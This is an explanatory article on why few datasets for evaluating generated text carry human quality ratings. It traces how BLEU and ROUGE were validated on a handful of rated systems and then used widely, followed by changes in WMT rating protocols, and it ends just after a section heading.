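# Benchmarks that pair generated outputs with human quality scores, and why most datasets lack such scores

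## What a human-scored benchmark contains and why most datasets lack one

A human-scored benchmark is a dataset that contains inputs, the outputs that several computer systems produced for them, and people's ratings of those outputs. The systems may translate, summarise, answer questions or caption images. Researchers use such benchmarks to find out which system people prefer and to check whether an automatic scoring program agrees with people. Most datasets in the field contain only inputs and reference answers written by people. Researchers still compare systems on these datasets by measuring how closely each output resembles the reference answer. They need human ratings to tell whether that resemblance reflects what readers care about, but few ratings exist for many tasks.

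### One item and its scores

An invented news story reads: "Engineers have found cracks in two supports of the Mill Lane bridge. The town council voted on Tuesday to close it to cars from 1 May while crews carry out repairs. People on foot can still cross." An editor writes the headline "Cracked bridge will close to cars in May for repairs." Three systems also write headlines, and a reader scores each one from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent).

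| System | Headline | Reader's score | Shared words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mill Lane bridge will close to cars | 4 | 50 |
| B | Drivers lose damaged Mill Lane bridge from 1 May while crews mend it | 5 | 20 |
| C | Cracked bridge will reopen to traffic | 2 | 40 |

The story and all the data that goes with it in the dataset form an *item*. The editor's headline is the *reference*, the systems' headlines are *outputs*, and the reader's marks are *human scores*. A dataset with only stories and editors' headlines would be a *reference-only dataset*.

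The last column comes from an *automatic metric*, a program that scores outputs. This one counts how many of the reference's ten words appear in the output. It is crude, but the two most popular metrics, BLEU (designed for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries), also count words and word sequences that the output and reference share. Other metrics compare the output with the source rather than a reference. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to score outputs.

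Here the metric scores C's false headline twice as high as B's, which is the best of the three. B scores low because its wording differs from the editor's. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, explain that open-ended tasks generally have far too many good answers for one reference, or a handful, to cover. We can see the problem here by comparing the metric's scores with the readers' scores. Comparing a metric with human scores is called *meta-evaluation*, and it is impossible without the readers' column.

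A human score can depend on the reference summary as well as the output. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) give an example from their benchmark, about a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto. They split the reference summary into 13 small facts and asked crowd workers which of these a reader could infer from the output of BART, a summarisation system. The workers judged that a reader could infer seven, including the 6–1 score, but not the other six, including the manager's name. BART also named the stadium but got no credit for it because the reference did not mention it. The meaning of a score also depends on the *rating protocol*, the fixed procedure by which raters see outputs and record their marks, so a benchmark that omits the protocol is hard to interpret.

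### Agreement about systems and agreement about items

Suppose the dataset has four items, the bridge story being item 1. Each cell below gives the reader's score and then the metric's.

| Item | System A | System B | System C | Pairs the metric orders correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 20 | 2 / 40 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 5 / 40 | 3 / 45 | 2 / 20 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 4 / 45 | 2 / 50 | 3 / 30 | 1 of 3 |
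| 4 | 5 / 45 | 4 / 25 | 1 / 30 | 2 of 3 |
| Average | 4.5 / 45 | 3.5 / 35 | 2.0 / 30 | 3 of 3 |

The metric's averages put A first, B second and C third, as the reader did. On single items, it orders six of the twelve pairs of outputs correctly, which is no better than chance. It agrees with the reader about A and B only on item 4, where it favours A by 20 points. It wrongly favours A by 30 points on item 1 and B by 5 points on each of the other two items. A's higher average is therefore partly due to the error on item 1.

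Researchers therefore report two kinds of correlation, a correlation being a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how well two sets of scores go together. For *system-level correlation* they average each system's scores over all items first and then correlate the averages. For *item-level correlation* they correlate the scores of the different outputs within each item and then average the results. In symbols, with *n* items, hᵢ and mᵢ for the human and metric scores of the outputs of item *i*, h̄ and m̄ for the systems' average scores, and K for whichever correlation the researcher picks:

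system level = K(h̄, m̄)

item level = (1/n) · Σᵢ K(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Bhandari and colleagues set out both formulas for summaries, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) still uses the same pair for passages that fill a gap in a story. The terms "summary-level", "sample-level" and, in translation, "segment-level" all refer to agreement on single items.

Which level matters depends on how the metric is used. A laboratory choosing between two systems can use a metric whose errors cancel out over a thousand items. Picking the best of several answers to one question, or flagging a bad translation before a customer reads it, requires item-level agreement, which a metric can lack even when its system-level agreement is high.

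For K there are two common choices. *Pearson correlation* measures how nearly the points fall on a straight line when one plots the human scores against the metric's, so the size of the gaps counts. *Kendall's tau* looks only at order. It takes every pair, counts those that the metric and the people order the same way (concordant) and those they order oppositely (discordant), and sets

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

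In the example, the averages give τ = 3/3 = 1 at the system level, while the four items give −1/3, 1/3, −1/3 and 1/3, which average to zero. Pearson correlation on the same system averages is about 0.95 rather than 1 because the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B in the reader's scores, but smaller in the metric's. When there are no ties, tau is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one. A variant called tau-b allows for ties, which are frequent when raters can give only five different scores.

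*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses tau because, in practice, people use a metric to learn which of two systems is better. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that tau penalizes a metric equally for swapping two nearly equal systems and for swapping a good one and a bad one. For that reason, the organisers of the yearly metrics competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference, switched to Pearson at the system level in 2014. However, Pearson gives a lower score to a metric that orders the systems perfectly if its scores don't have a linear relationship with the human scores.

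The made-up table exaggerates a gap that does occur. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found only one statistically significant system-level correlation between a metric and people. It was also the highest at that level, at 0.73, between METEOR (another word-matching metric) and ratings of whether the text kept the right meaning. At the sentence level, every correlation was significant but rather low. Significance is hard to reach at the system level because there are so few systems to correlate. Three systems can be ranked in six ways, so a metric that scored at random would produce the right ranking a sixth of the time. Correlations are not always weaker at the item level. For systems that copied sentences out of the article, Bhandari and colleagues found that most metrics were better at comparing single summaries than at comparing systems.

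A second reader might score the outputs differently, giving headline B a 3 for its clumsy phrasing. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how closely different raters score the same outputs. The percentage of matching scores is a poor measure of it. If 95 outputs in 100 are acceptable, two raters who tick "acceptable" without reading will agree every time. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bhandari and colleagues reached 0.66 after removing, for each article, the worker who disagreed with the majority most often.

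### Why the scores are missing

References often already exist, and researchers only have to collect them. CNN/Daily Mail, the most used summarisation dataset of the past decade, began as a question-answering dataset built from news articles that each carried a few bullet points. *Newsroom* (2018) recounts that summarisation researchers joined each article's bullet points into one text and treated that as its summary. *At Which Level Should We Extract?* (2020) notes that news editors had written the bullet points as highlights of the story. The figures in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) add up to 312,085 articles with such highlights. The same paper describes XSum, another news dataset, which has 226,711 articles, each with a one-sentence summary.

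Dataset builders can't collect all the human scores in advance, because each score applies to a particular output and future systems' outputs don't exist yet. The builders could have people rate the outputs of existing systems, but a system that arrives a year later will produce new sentences that no one has rated. The old references still work for the new system, and a metric can compare its output with them in minutes. Even existing outputs take work to obtain. Bhandari and colleagues had to write to the developers of the 25 systems whose summaries they wanted rated.

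Scoring outputs takes many more human ratings than a dataset needs references. A dataset of 1,000 items needs 1,000 references, which are collected once. Scoring 20 systems on it with three ratings per output takes 1,000 × 20 × 3 = 60,000 ratings, and each additional system adds 3,000.

The cost depends on how carefully people read. Bhandari and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.15 to rate a summary made of copied sentences and $0.20 to rate one in new words. At those rates, 60,000 ratings would cost $9,000 to $12,000, before platform fees and discarded ratings. Bhandari's team discarded 2,258 of its 10,000 annotations as unreliable. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite a more careful protocol for finding factual errors in texts of about 300 words. Each text took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. At that rate, scoring 20 systems on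 1,000 items would cost $600,000, and each additional system would add $30,000. The protocol caught kinds of error that automatic metrics missed, but few research groups can afford it.

They save money by having people rate fewer outputs. The 10,000 annotations just mentioned covered only 100 of the 11,490 articles in the CNN/Daily Mail test set, under one per cent. That is a typical number; *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers and found a median of 100 rated instances. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on systems that write longer texts, and found a median of 170 rated samples and three annotators. In none of the 284 had the researchers calculated beforehand how many samples they would need to detect a difference between systems. *Better than Random* (2024) surveyed 1,404 papers and found 270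 in which people rated only part of the test set to save labour. Of those 270, 39.3 per cent gave no information on how that part was chosen.

Ratings from small studies could be combined if they were public, but mostly they aren't. Gehrmann and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from three 2021 conferences. Of these, 48 included a human evaluation, but only one released the individual ratings. Two papers out of 65 released the systems' outputs on the test set, so in nearly all other cases outsiders could not have collected new ratings of the same texts. Most of the 48 studies used about 100 data points. If that holds for the 47 that kept their ratings private, the ratings of some 4,700 texts are unavailable from a sample of 66 papers.

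Readers instead get only the bottom row of the table (4.5, 3.5 and 2.0). A metric checked against that row looks perfect, but it does no better than chance on the rows above, which remain unpublished.

That count is five years old, and the newer surveys measure how well researchers document their ratings rather than whether they release them. Their results give little reason to expect much improvement. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. Researchers had made their instructions to annotators available for 34 per cent of the tasks. Throughout the period, they documented ratings of model outputs less well than annotation meant for a new dataset. This is probably because the annotations are the main product of a dataset paper, while a paper presenting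 a new system mostly needs their average for its results.

Asking the researchers afterwards doesn't help much either. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) looked for earlier human evaluations to repeat and found that only 13 per cent of the papers had low enough barriers and enough obtainable information to be candidates. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) urges researchers to release full sets of system outputs so that others can try new metrics on them. *Evaluating NLG systems* (2023), a short guide for beginners, includes a "bonus tip" after its numbered advice that recommends archiving all outputs along with the averaged and individual ratings.

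Researchers also have little pressure to collect human scores, since they can publish without them. Of the 2023 papers that Schmidtová and colleagues examined, 94 per cent used automatic metrics and 57 per cent used human evaluation, and only a small minority compared the results of the two. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. The share using automatic metrics stayed at about 95 per cent, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent. By 2025, LLM judges were more common than human raters, though few researchers had checked the judges against people. Mei and colleagues found a similar decline in papers on longer texts at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where 192 of 289 such papers (66 per cent) included human evaluation in 2023 and 351 of 806 (44 per cent) did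 in 2025.

Gehrmann and colleagues describe a circular problem. Better metrics would make evaluation cheaper, but researchers need system outputs and many human ratings to build and test those metrics. The outputs and ratings come from the same evaluations that people skip or don't share.

Little human-scored data was public by 2021. That year, Scialom and Hill assembled 11 human-scored datasets in *BEAMetrics*, including one they had to make themselves, to test metrics on translation, summarisation, simplification, captioning, question answering and the description of tables. The 11 hold about 508,000 scored examples, of which 480,332 come from a single translation competition. The other tasks together have about 27,500, less than a tenth of the number of references in CNN/Daily Mail alone. Translation has so many scores because the organisers of WMT gather many systems' outputs on the same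 texts each year and have people rate them together, not because translation researchers often run their own studies. Yang and colleagues found human evaluation in only 26 per cent of translation papers.

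## Metrics tested on a few scored systems and then trusted everywhere, 1966 to 2020

Large sets of human scores usually exist because a funder wanted a question answered. In the 1960s the US government was paying for software that translated Russian science into English, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of scientists, had to advise whether the money was well spent. The committee funded an experiment to find out how good the translations were.

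### Programmes that paid for ratings

ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes an experiment that John B. Carroll designed. He took six English translations of a Russian book about machines and thought, three by people and three by computers, and drew 144 sentences at random from four of the book's passages. Eighteen of the raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and another 18 read scientific Russian well. They scored each translated sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. Then they read the original, or a careful English version if they knew no Russian, and scored how much it added to what they had already understood, so a higher score meant that the translation had conveyed less.

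No rater saw two translations of the same sentence, so each of the 864 translated sentences received six ratings on each scale. Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and some machine translations of sentences scored above some human ones. Carroll concluded that a reliable average needs a fairly large sample of sentences and at least three or four raters. Rating six translations of part of one book took each person an hour of training and three 90-minute sessions, a total of 198 hours across all raters. Carroll ended by asking for a system that could assess any translation easily and reliably.

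The US Defense Department's research agency (DARPA, at times called ARPA) faced the same problem in the 1990s, when it was funding three very different translation systems. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) reports that in 1992 the agency asked panels of professional translators to mark the outputs, which took them 26 minutes per passage. It was hard to get enough experts for a week and harder to get them to agree, so the agency tried asking raters who knew only English two simpler questions. For *adequacy*, raters judged how much of the information in each short fragment of a professional translation also appeared in the output. For *fluency*, they judged whether each sentence of the output read like good English, without seeing the professional translation. They used five-point scales and took 11 minutes per passage for adequacy and four for fluency.

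The cheaper fluency and adequacy ratings also separated the systems better than the expert panel did. White and colleagues divided the variance between the systems' averages by the average variance within a system, and got 2.2 for the expert panel, 3.3 for fluency and 4.1 for adequacy. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes the January 1994 round, in which thirty people judged 500 translations in a day and produced 23,060 data points. The scores depended significantly on the rater, the text, its subject and its position in the booklet, so the organisers had to control for all four. Translation evaluations used adequacy and fluency until the late 2000s, when they turned to ranking outputs against each other.

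Summarisation researchers got their ratings from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly competition that the US standards agency NIST ran from 2001. Lin and Hovy describe the procedure in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003). An assessor wrote a model summary, which a program split into units such as sentences. For each unit, the assessor marked the parts of a system's summary that shared content with it, then recorded whether those parts expressed all, most, some or hardly any of the unit's content (scored as 1, ¾, ½ and ¼). The average over the units is the *coverage* score. If the model summary has four units and the system expresses all of two, some of the third and nothing of the fourth, its coverage is (1 + 1 + ½ + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

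Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on DUC's scale would take over 3,000 hours of work. A team that changed its system every few days could not wait that long.

### How BLEU computes a score

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in 2002 as a substitute for raters during development. It measures how much of an output also occurs in one or more reference translations. Take this reference, which has 11 words:

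*the council will close the old bridge to cars from May*

A system produces this output, also of 11 words:

*the council will open the old bridge to cars from May*

BLEU first splits the output into *n-grams*, sequences of *n* consecutive words, for *n* from 1 to 4. For each length it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Ten of the 11 single words match. The wrong word "open" appears in two of the ten pairs, three of the nine triples and four of the eight four-word sequences, so the precisions are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8.

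Plain precision would give some repetitive outputs a perfect score for single words. For example, every word of "the bridge the bridge the bridge" occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, so that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. The reference has "the" twice and "bridge" once, so only three of the output's six words count, and its precision is 0.5.

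Precision would also reward saying very little. An output that consisted only of "the old bridge" would have perfect precision for one, two and three words. BLEU counters this with a *brevity penalty*, BP, which depends on the output's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

BP = 1 if c > r, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

For three words against 11 the penalty is e^(1 − 11/3), or about 0.07, so the output loses 93 per cent of its score. When the lengths are equal the penalty is 1 and changes nothing. The final score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

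BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

For the output above this gives 1 × (10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very high for a sentence that would lead drivers to believe the opposite of the truth. BLEU normally adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so any one sentence has little influence on the score.

ROUGE, the summarisation metric that followed, reverses the comparison. ROUGE-N measures the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, because a summary should cover what the reference covers. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Lin motivates it with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, since each shares one word pair with the reference, while ROUGE-L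 gives them 0.75 and 0.5.

### How well the first tests went

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five Chinese-to-English translators, three machines and two people. Twenty judges, ten of them native speakers of Chinese, scored 50 sentences from each translator. BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the English-speaking judges and 0.96 with the Chinese-speaking ones. Both correlations were calculated from only five points, and two of those were human translators who scored well above every machine, a gap that almost any sensible measure would have found. NIST then repeated the comparison for Arabic and Chinese in its yearly translation evaluations, which Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (2006), count as the main further support for the metric.

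An early test on summarisation showed that a metric may not transfer well from one task to another. Lin and Hovy ran IBM's BLEU program, unchanged, on the 2001 DUC summaries. With one reference, its ranking of the 14 summarisers of single articles (11 systems, two people and a trivial baseline) had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the assessors' ranking. They then counted the single words of the model summary that the output also contained, leaving out function words such as "the", and got rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 across the tasks. Counting four-word sequences instead gave between 0.34 and 0.75. On single articles, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 for single words and 0.02 for four-word sequences. Lin and Hovy suggest that long matches favour wordiness, since a summary that writes "United States of America" in full scores above one that writes "United States", although a good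 summary should prefer the shorter name. They needed DUC's human scores to find that the long sequences BLEU includes did badly on summaries.

Lin (2004) tested 17 versions of ROUGE against three years of DUC scores. The table gives the system-level Pearson correlations for two of those versions, using a single reference.

| DUC task | Systems | Rated summaries per system | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
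| One article in 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article in 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article in about 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE's correlations with human scores are impressive for summaries of single articles. For summaries of several articles, two of the three ROUGE-L correlations are too low to rule out chance with so few systems. Leaving out function words raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86 on the 2001 multi-article task, but slightly lowered ROUGE-2's on the 2001 single-article task. The best version therefore depended on the task, and Lin called achieving high correlation on multi-article summaries an open problem.

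A DUC coverage score records how much of one model summary a system's summary contains, and ROUGE estimates the same thing by counting shared words. The high correlations show that word overlap is a good stand-in for a person's judgement of content overlap with that one summary, but not that readers would prefer the summaries with the most overlap, because nobody in these tests asked them. DARPA's adequacy ratings and the later NIST translation ratings had the same limit, except for the fluency ratings, since raters judged adequacy against a professional translation.

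### From a few rated systems to everything else

Researchers needed only a reference to compute either metric, and references were widely available. By 2006, according to Callison-Burch and colleagues, conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any translated sentences. Workshops ranked systems by BLEU, often without having anyone check the ranking. Developers also used BLEU to tune their systems. *Minimum error rate training*, a method from 2003, adjusts a translation system's settings to maximize its BLEU score on a sample of texts.

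Researchers used ROUGE even further outside the conditions of its first tests, which covered news articles from 2001 to 2003, short summaries and the systems of that time. It became the standard measure on CNN/Daily Mail, where most articles have no human scores. Researchers then used it to evaluate summaries of other kinds of text and summaries from much later systems. In *References Matter* (2025), Casola, Liu and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers from recent conferences and found ROUGE in 79 per cent of them.

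When researchers collected human ratings in new settings, the results often disagreed with earlier ones. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces the findings on ROUGE. One study of news summaries found ROUGE-1, the most common version, to be the weakest and ROUGE-4 the strongest. ROUGE-3 did well on summaries of scientific articles. A third study, on another dataset, found ROUGE-1 best. On summaries of meetings, ROUGE correlated only weakly with human ratings. In code generation, where researchers often use BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4, neither metric showed whether the code did what it should. Researchers who have a new dataset without human scores cannot tell which of these cases it resembles.

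### What is missing without human scores

A high BLEU or ROUGE score shows that an output shares many words with a reference. The score indicates quality only if people tend to prefer outputs closer to the reference, on that task and among outputs of about that quality. Testing this requires human judgments, which a reference-only dataset lacks.

Adding references is of limited help in testing a metric. With several references for each item, a researcher can score one against the others, and if a competently written reference scores poorly, the metric is flawed. The researcher can also shuffle the words of a reference and check that its score drops. These tests can expose a bad metric, but passing them is weak evidence that a metric is good, because real systems make different errors, such as dropping a negation or inventing a date. The tests don't show whether the metric penalises those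 errors as much as readers do.

The premise can hold on one task and fail on another because good outputs vary more on some tasks than on others. A translator has to convey what the source text says, so two good translations share many words, whereas two good replies to "Are you free on Saturday?" may share none.

A metric's agreement with human scores can also hold at one level of quality and fail at the next. When most outputs are half gibberish, those that share many words with the reference are probably the ones that make sense. Once all outputs are fluent and mostly right, much of their remaining difference from the reference is just word choice. Peyrard (2019) found that metrics increasingly disagree with each other on highly rated summaries.

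The bridge sentence shows what can go wrong. Compare the false output with a correct paraphrase of the same length, "from May the council is banning cars on the old bridge":

| Matches with the reference | "… will open the old bridge …" (false) | "… is banning cars …" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Pairs | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Triples | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Four-word sequences | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
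| BLEU | 0.70 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (share of the reference) | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The correct sentence gets a BLEU score of zero because it has no four-word match and BLEU multiplies the match rates for each phrase length. The zero is partly an artefact of scoring a single sentence. But the false sentence still scores higher, 0.85 to 0.54, if we count only matches of one or two words.

Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two machine translations of a sentence from NIST's 2005 evaluation. In the reference translations, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One system's output correctly said that Kharazi "will not attend" because the king had accused Iran of "interfering". The other was too garbled for a reader to learn that the minister was staying away. The garbled translation matched the references in 27 single words, 20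 pairs, 15 triples and 10 four-word sequences, and the good one in 24, 19, 15 and 12, so the two are about equal by BLEU's counts. The two judges gave the good translation 5 and 4 for adequacy and the garbled one 3 and 2, and their fluency scores were the same as their adequacy scores.

Such errors in BLEU should cancel out over a whole test set if the systems paraphrase about equally often. If one system habitually words things differently from the reference, it keeps losing points, and a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

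### Systems of different kinds

Callison-Burch and colleagues found such a case in the same 2005 evaluation. Seven entries had translated Arabic news into English, and two judges had scored every sentence. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Excluding it raised the squared correlation (R²) between BLEU and human scores from 0.14 to 0.87 for adequacy and from 0.002 to 0.74 for fluency.

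English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped produce the odd entry by choosing among the computer's suggestions for each phrase and then editing the result. The other six were all *statistical* systems, which learn from existing translations how to render short phrases. They had learnt from the same collection of texts, and developers had tuned most of them to score well on BLEU. BLEU ranked these six relatively accurately but was badly wrong about the human-edited entry.

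Callison-Burch and colleagues also ran a test with machines only, since a human-edited entry could be a special case. They compared a statistical French-to-English system with Systran, a commercial product that used hand-written rules. They also trained a weaker version of the statistical system on a sixty-fourth of the data, to bring its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each of the three systems, and Systran's translations were far better than their BLEU score suggested. The statistical systems built their sentences from phrases in earlier human translations of the same kind of text, which probably made their wording closer to the references than Systran's was.

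BLEU's loose treatment of word order adds to the problem. The metric checks order only within matching sequences, so one can cut an output wherever two neighbouring words don't match the reference and rearrange the pieces without lowering the score. For an 18-word sentence with ten matching pairs, this allows at least 8! = 40,320 arrangements with the same score or a similar one, nearly all of them nonsense. For some sentences from a leading system, the number was above 10⁷³. A system tuned to maximise BLEU therefore has many ways to keep its score while its translations get worse.

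An unusual system can also make a metric look better than it is. Suppose people give five systems the scores 72, 71, 70, 69 and 40, and a metric gives them 30, 32, 31, 33 and 10. The Pearson correlation is 0.98. Without the last system, it falls to −0.8, because the metric ranks the other four in nearly the reverse of the raters' order. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found this effect in the 2019 WMT evaluation. When systems whose human scores lay unusually far from the median were removed, metrics that had seemed almost perfect for some language pairs lost a good part of their correlation. The paper advised researchers to stop drawing important conclusions from small differences in metric scores alone, and to replace BLEU with newer metrics.

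The same problem affects the first validations. IBM's five data points included two human translators at the top, who had the same effect as the poor system at the bottom of the example. A correlation of 0.99 on such data was not good evidence that BLEU could distinguish two machine systems of nearly equal quality, which is what most papers came to use it for.

### Tasks with more freedom

Researchers were already using BLEU to compare dialogue systems when *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested it and other metrics against human ratings. The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a chat room for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. Each had five possible next replies: one from each of three systems, one written by a person for the study, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers rated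 how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. Word-overlap metrics and metrics based on word meanings correlated very weakly with the ratings on Twitter and not at all on Ubuntu. The test should have been easy, since a random reply and one written by a person differ so much in quality.

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) examined a task that allows much less freedom than conversation, which is turning structured facts about restaurants and hotels, such as a name, a price range and an area, into a sentence. Crowd workers rated the outputs of three systems on three datasets for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality, and the study compared these ratings with 21 metrics. On single outputs, no metric correlated even moderately with the ratings, and each metric's performance varied with the dataset and the system. The metrics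 agreed better with people when scores were averaged over whole systems. Oliva and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the metrics could pick out bad outputs but struggled to separate middling ones from good ones. This fits the point about levels of quality, and it means that a metric becomes less useful as systems improve.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collects 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU diagnostically in machine translation, to check during development whether a system is improving. It doesn't support using BLEU on other tasks, on individual texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim, all of which researchers were doing by then.

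### The case for using them anyway

None of these critics wanted to abolish automatic metrics. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought BLEU's advantages "very strong" and listed three proper uses: following broad, gradual changes in a single system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning a system's settings until a better metric came along. A developer may try dozens of variants in a month, and most would go untested if each had to be rated by hand. Two versions of one system also tend to paraphrase in the same way, so comparing them mostly avoids the main source of unfairness. The R² of 0.87 among the six similar NIST entries fits this defence.

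This defends only a narrow practice, though. The 0.87 comes from six systems, and Callison-Burch and colleagues could see where BLEU worked and where it failed only because NIST had paid for human ratings of all seven. A researcher who has only reference translations can't check whether two systems are similar enough for BLEU to compare them reliably. The most important published comparisons are often between a new approach and an old one, where the defence is weakest. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that relying on BLEU had already done some harm. Several teams had added grammatical analysis to their translation systems, or a step that picks the right sense of an ambiguous word, and had seen no gain in BLEU. Those ideas were worth testing again with human raters, because a real improvement might not have raised the score.

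### A change of references

Even those who accept closeness to a reference as the goal must decide which reference to use. Most summarisation datasets have only one per item, and another competent writer would have written a different one. Casola and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters, using three datasets with several human summaries per text: SummEval, with 100 news articles and 11 summaries of each; GUMSum, with 48 texts from 12 genres and five summaries of each; and DUC's 2004 collection, with 489 news texts and usually four very short summaries of each.

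They first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text. On SummEval, the human summaries averaged 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a low score for texts that serve as the metric's standard of quality. Scores also varied widely among the human summaries of a single article, with an average gap of about 35 points between the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores, while the outputs of all the systems differed by less than 20.

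Then they picked a reference at random for every text, ranked the systems by each metric, and repeated this 100 times to see whether the choice of reference changed the rankings. On SummEval, which had 20 systems, each metric's rankings agreed only weakly to moderately with one another for BLEU and ROUGE, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Two laboratories testing the same systems on the same articles could therefore find different systems best because different writers had produced their references. ROUGE usually keeps the best match among the references, and in that form it needed five to ten references per article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings in context, so it gives some credit for synonyms. METEOR, which also accepts synonyms, was fairly stable too, as was BLEURT, a neural network trained on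 human ratings. On the 2004 DUC texts every metric was stable, probably because the summaries were limited to 75 characters, which left writers little room to differ.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Ranking systems by output length, for example, would give the same order whatever the references. Casola and colleagues therefore also needed human scores, which they had to collect for GUMSum. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the summaries by four large language models and the five by people for each text, without knowing which were which. The models mostly did as well as the people or better. Claude 3.5's summaries, for instance, averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, and the human ones 4.54. The metrics' scores for individual summaries correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings. Adding references brought the metrics closer to the human ratings on SummEval,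 whose ratings cover systems from 2017 to 2019, but made no difference or lowered the correlation slightly on GUMSum.

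## How translation raters came to mark errors, 2007 to 2026

WMT has had people rate its competing translation systems every year since 2006. In the first two years, the raters came from the competing teams and gave five-point marks for adequacy and fluency, much as DARPA's raters had. The organisers have since changed the protocol several times to get more reliable judgments at an affordable price. Human scores from different years therefore mean different things, and a metric that agrees with scores from one protocol may not agree with those from another.

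Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Der Stadtrat sperrt die alte Brücke ab Mai für Autos", which means "The council is closing the old bridge to cars from May." It produces "The council will open the old bridge to cars since May." "Open" reverses the meaning, and "since" is a minor grammatical error. The table shows what a rater might record under each protocol.

| Protocol | Use at WMT | Record for the bridge sentence | Score of a system |
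|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ranking | 2008–2016 | Second of three translations | Average rank, or a strength estimated from wins and losses |
| Direct Assessment | 2017–2023 | 40 out of 100 | Average score, adjusted for strict and lenient raters |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Tests of metrics, from 2021 | One major and one minor error, 6 penalty points | Average penalty (lower is better) |
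| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | 2024–2025 | The same two errors, and 30 out of 100 | Average score |
| Contrastive ESA | 2026 | The same two errors, and 20 out of 100, with other translations alongside | Average score |

### Ranking translations, then scoring them singly

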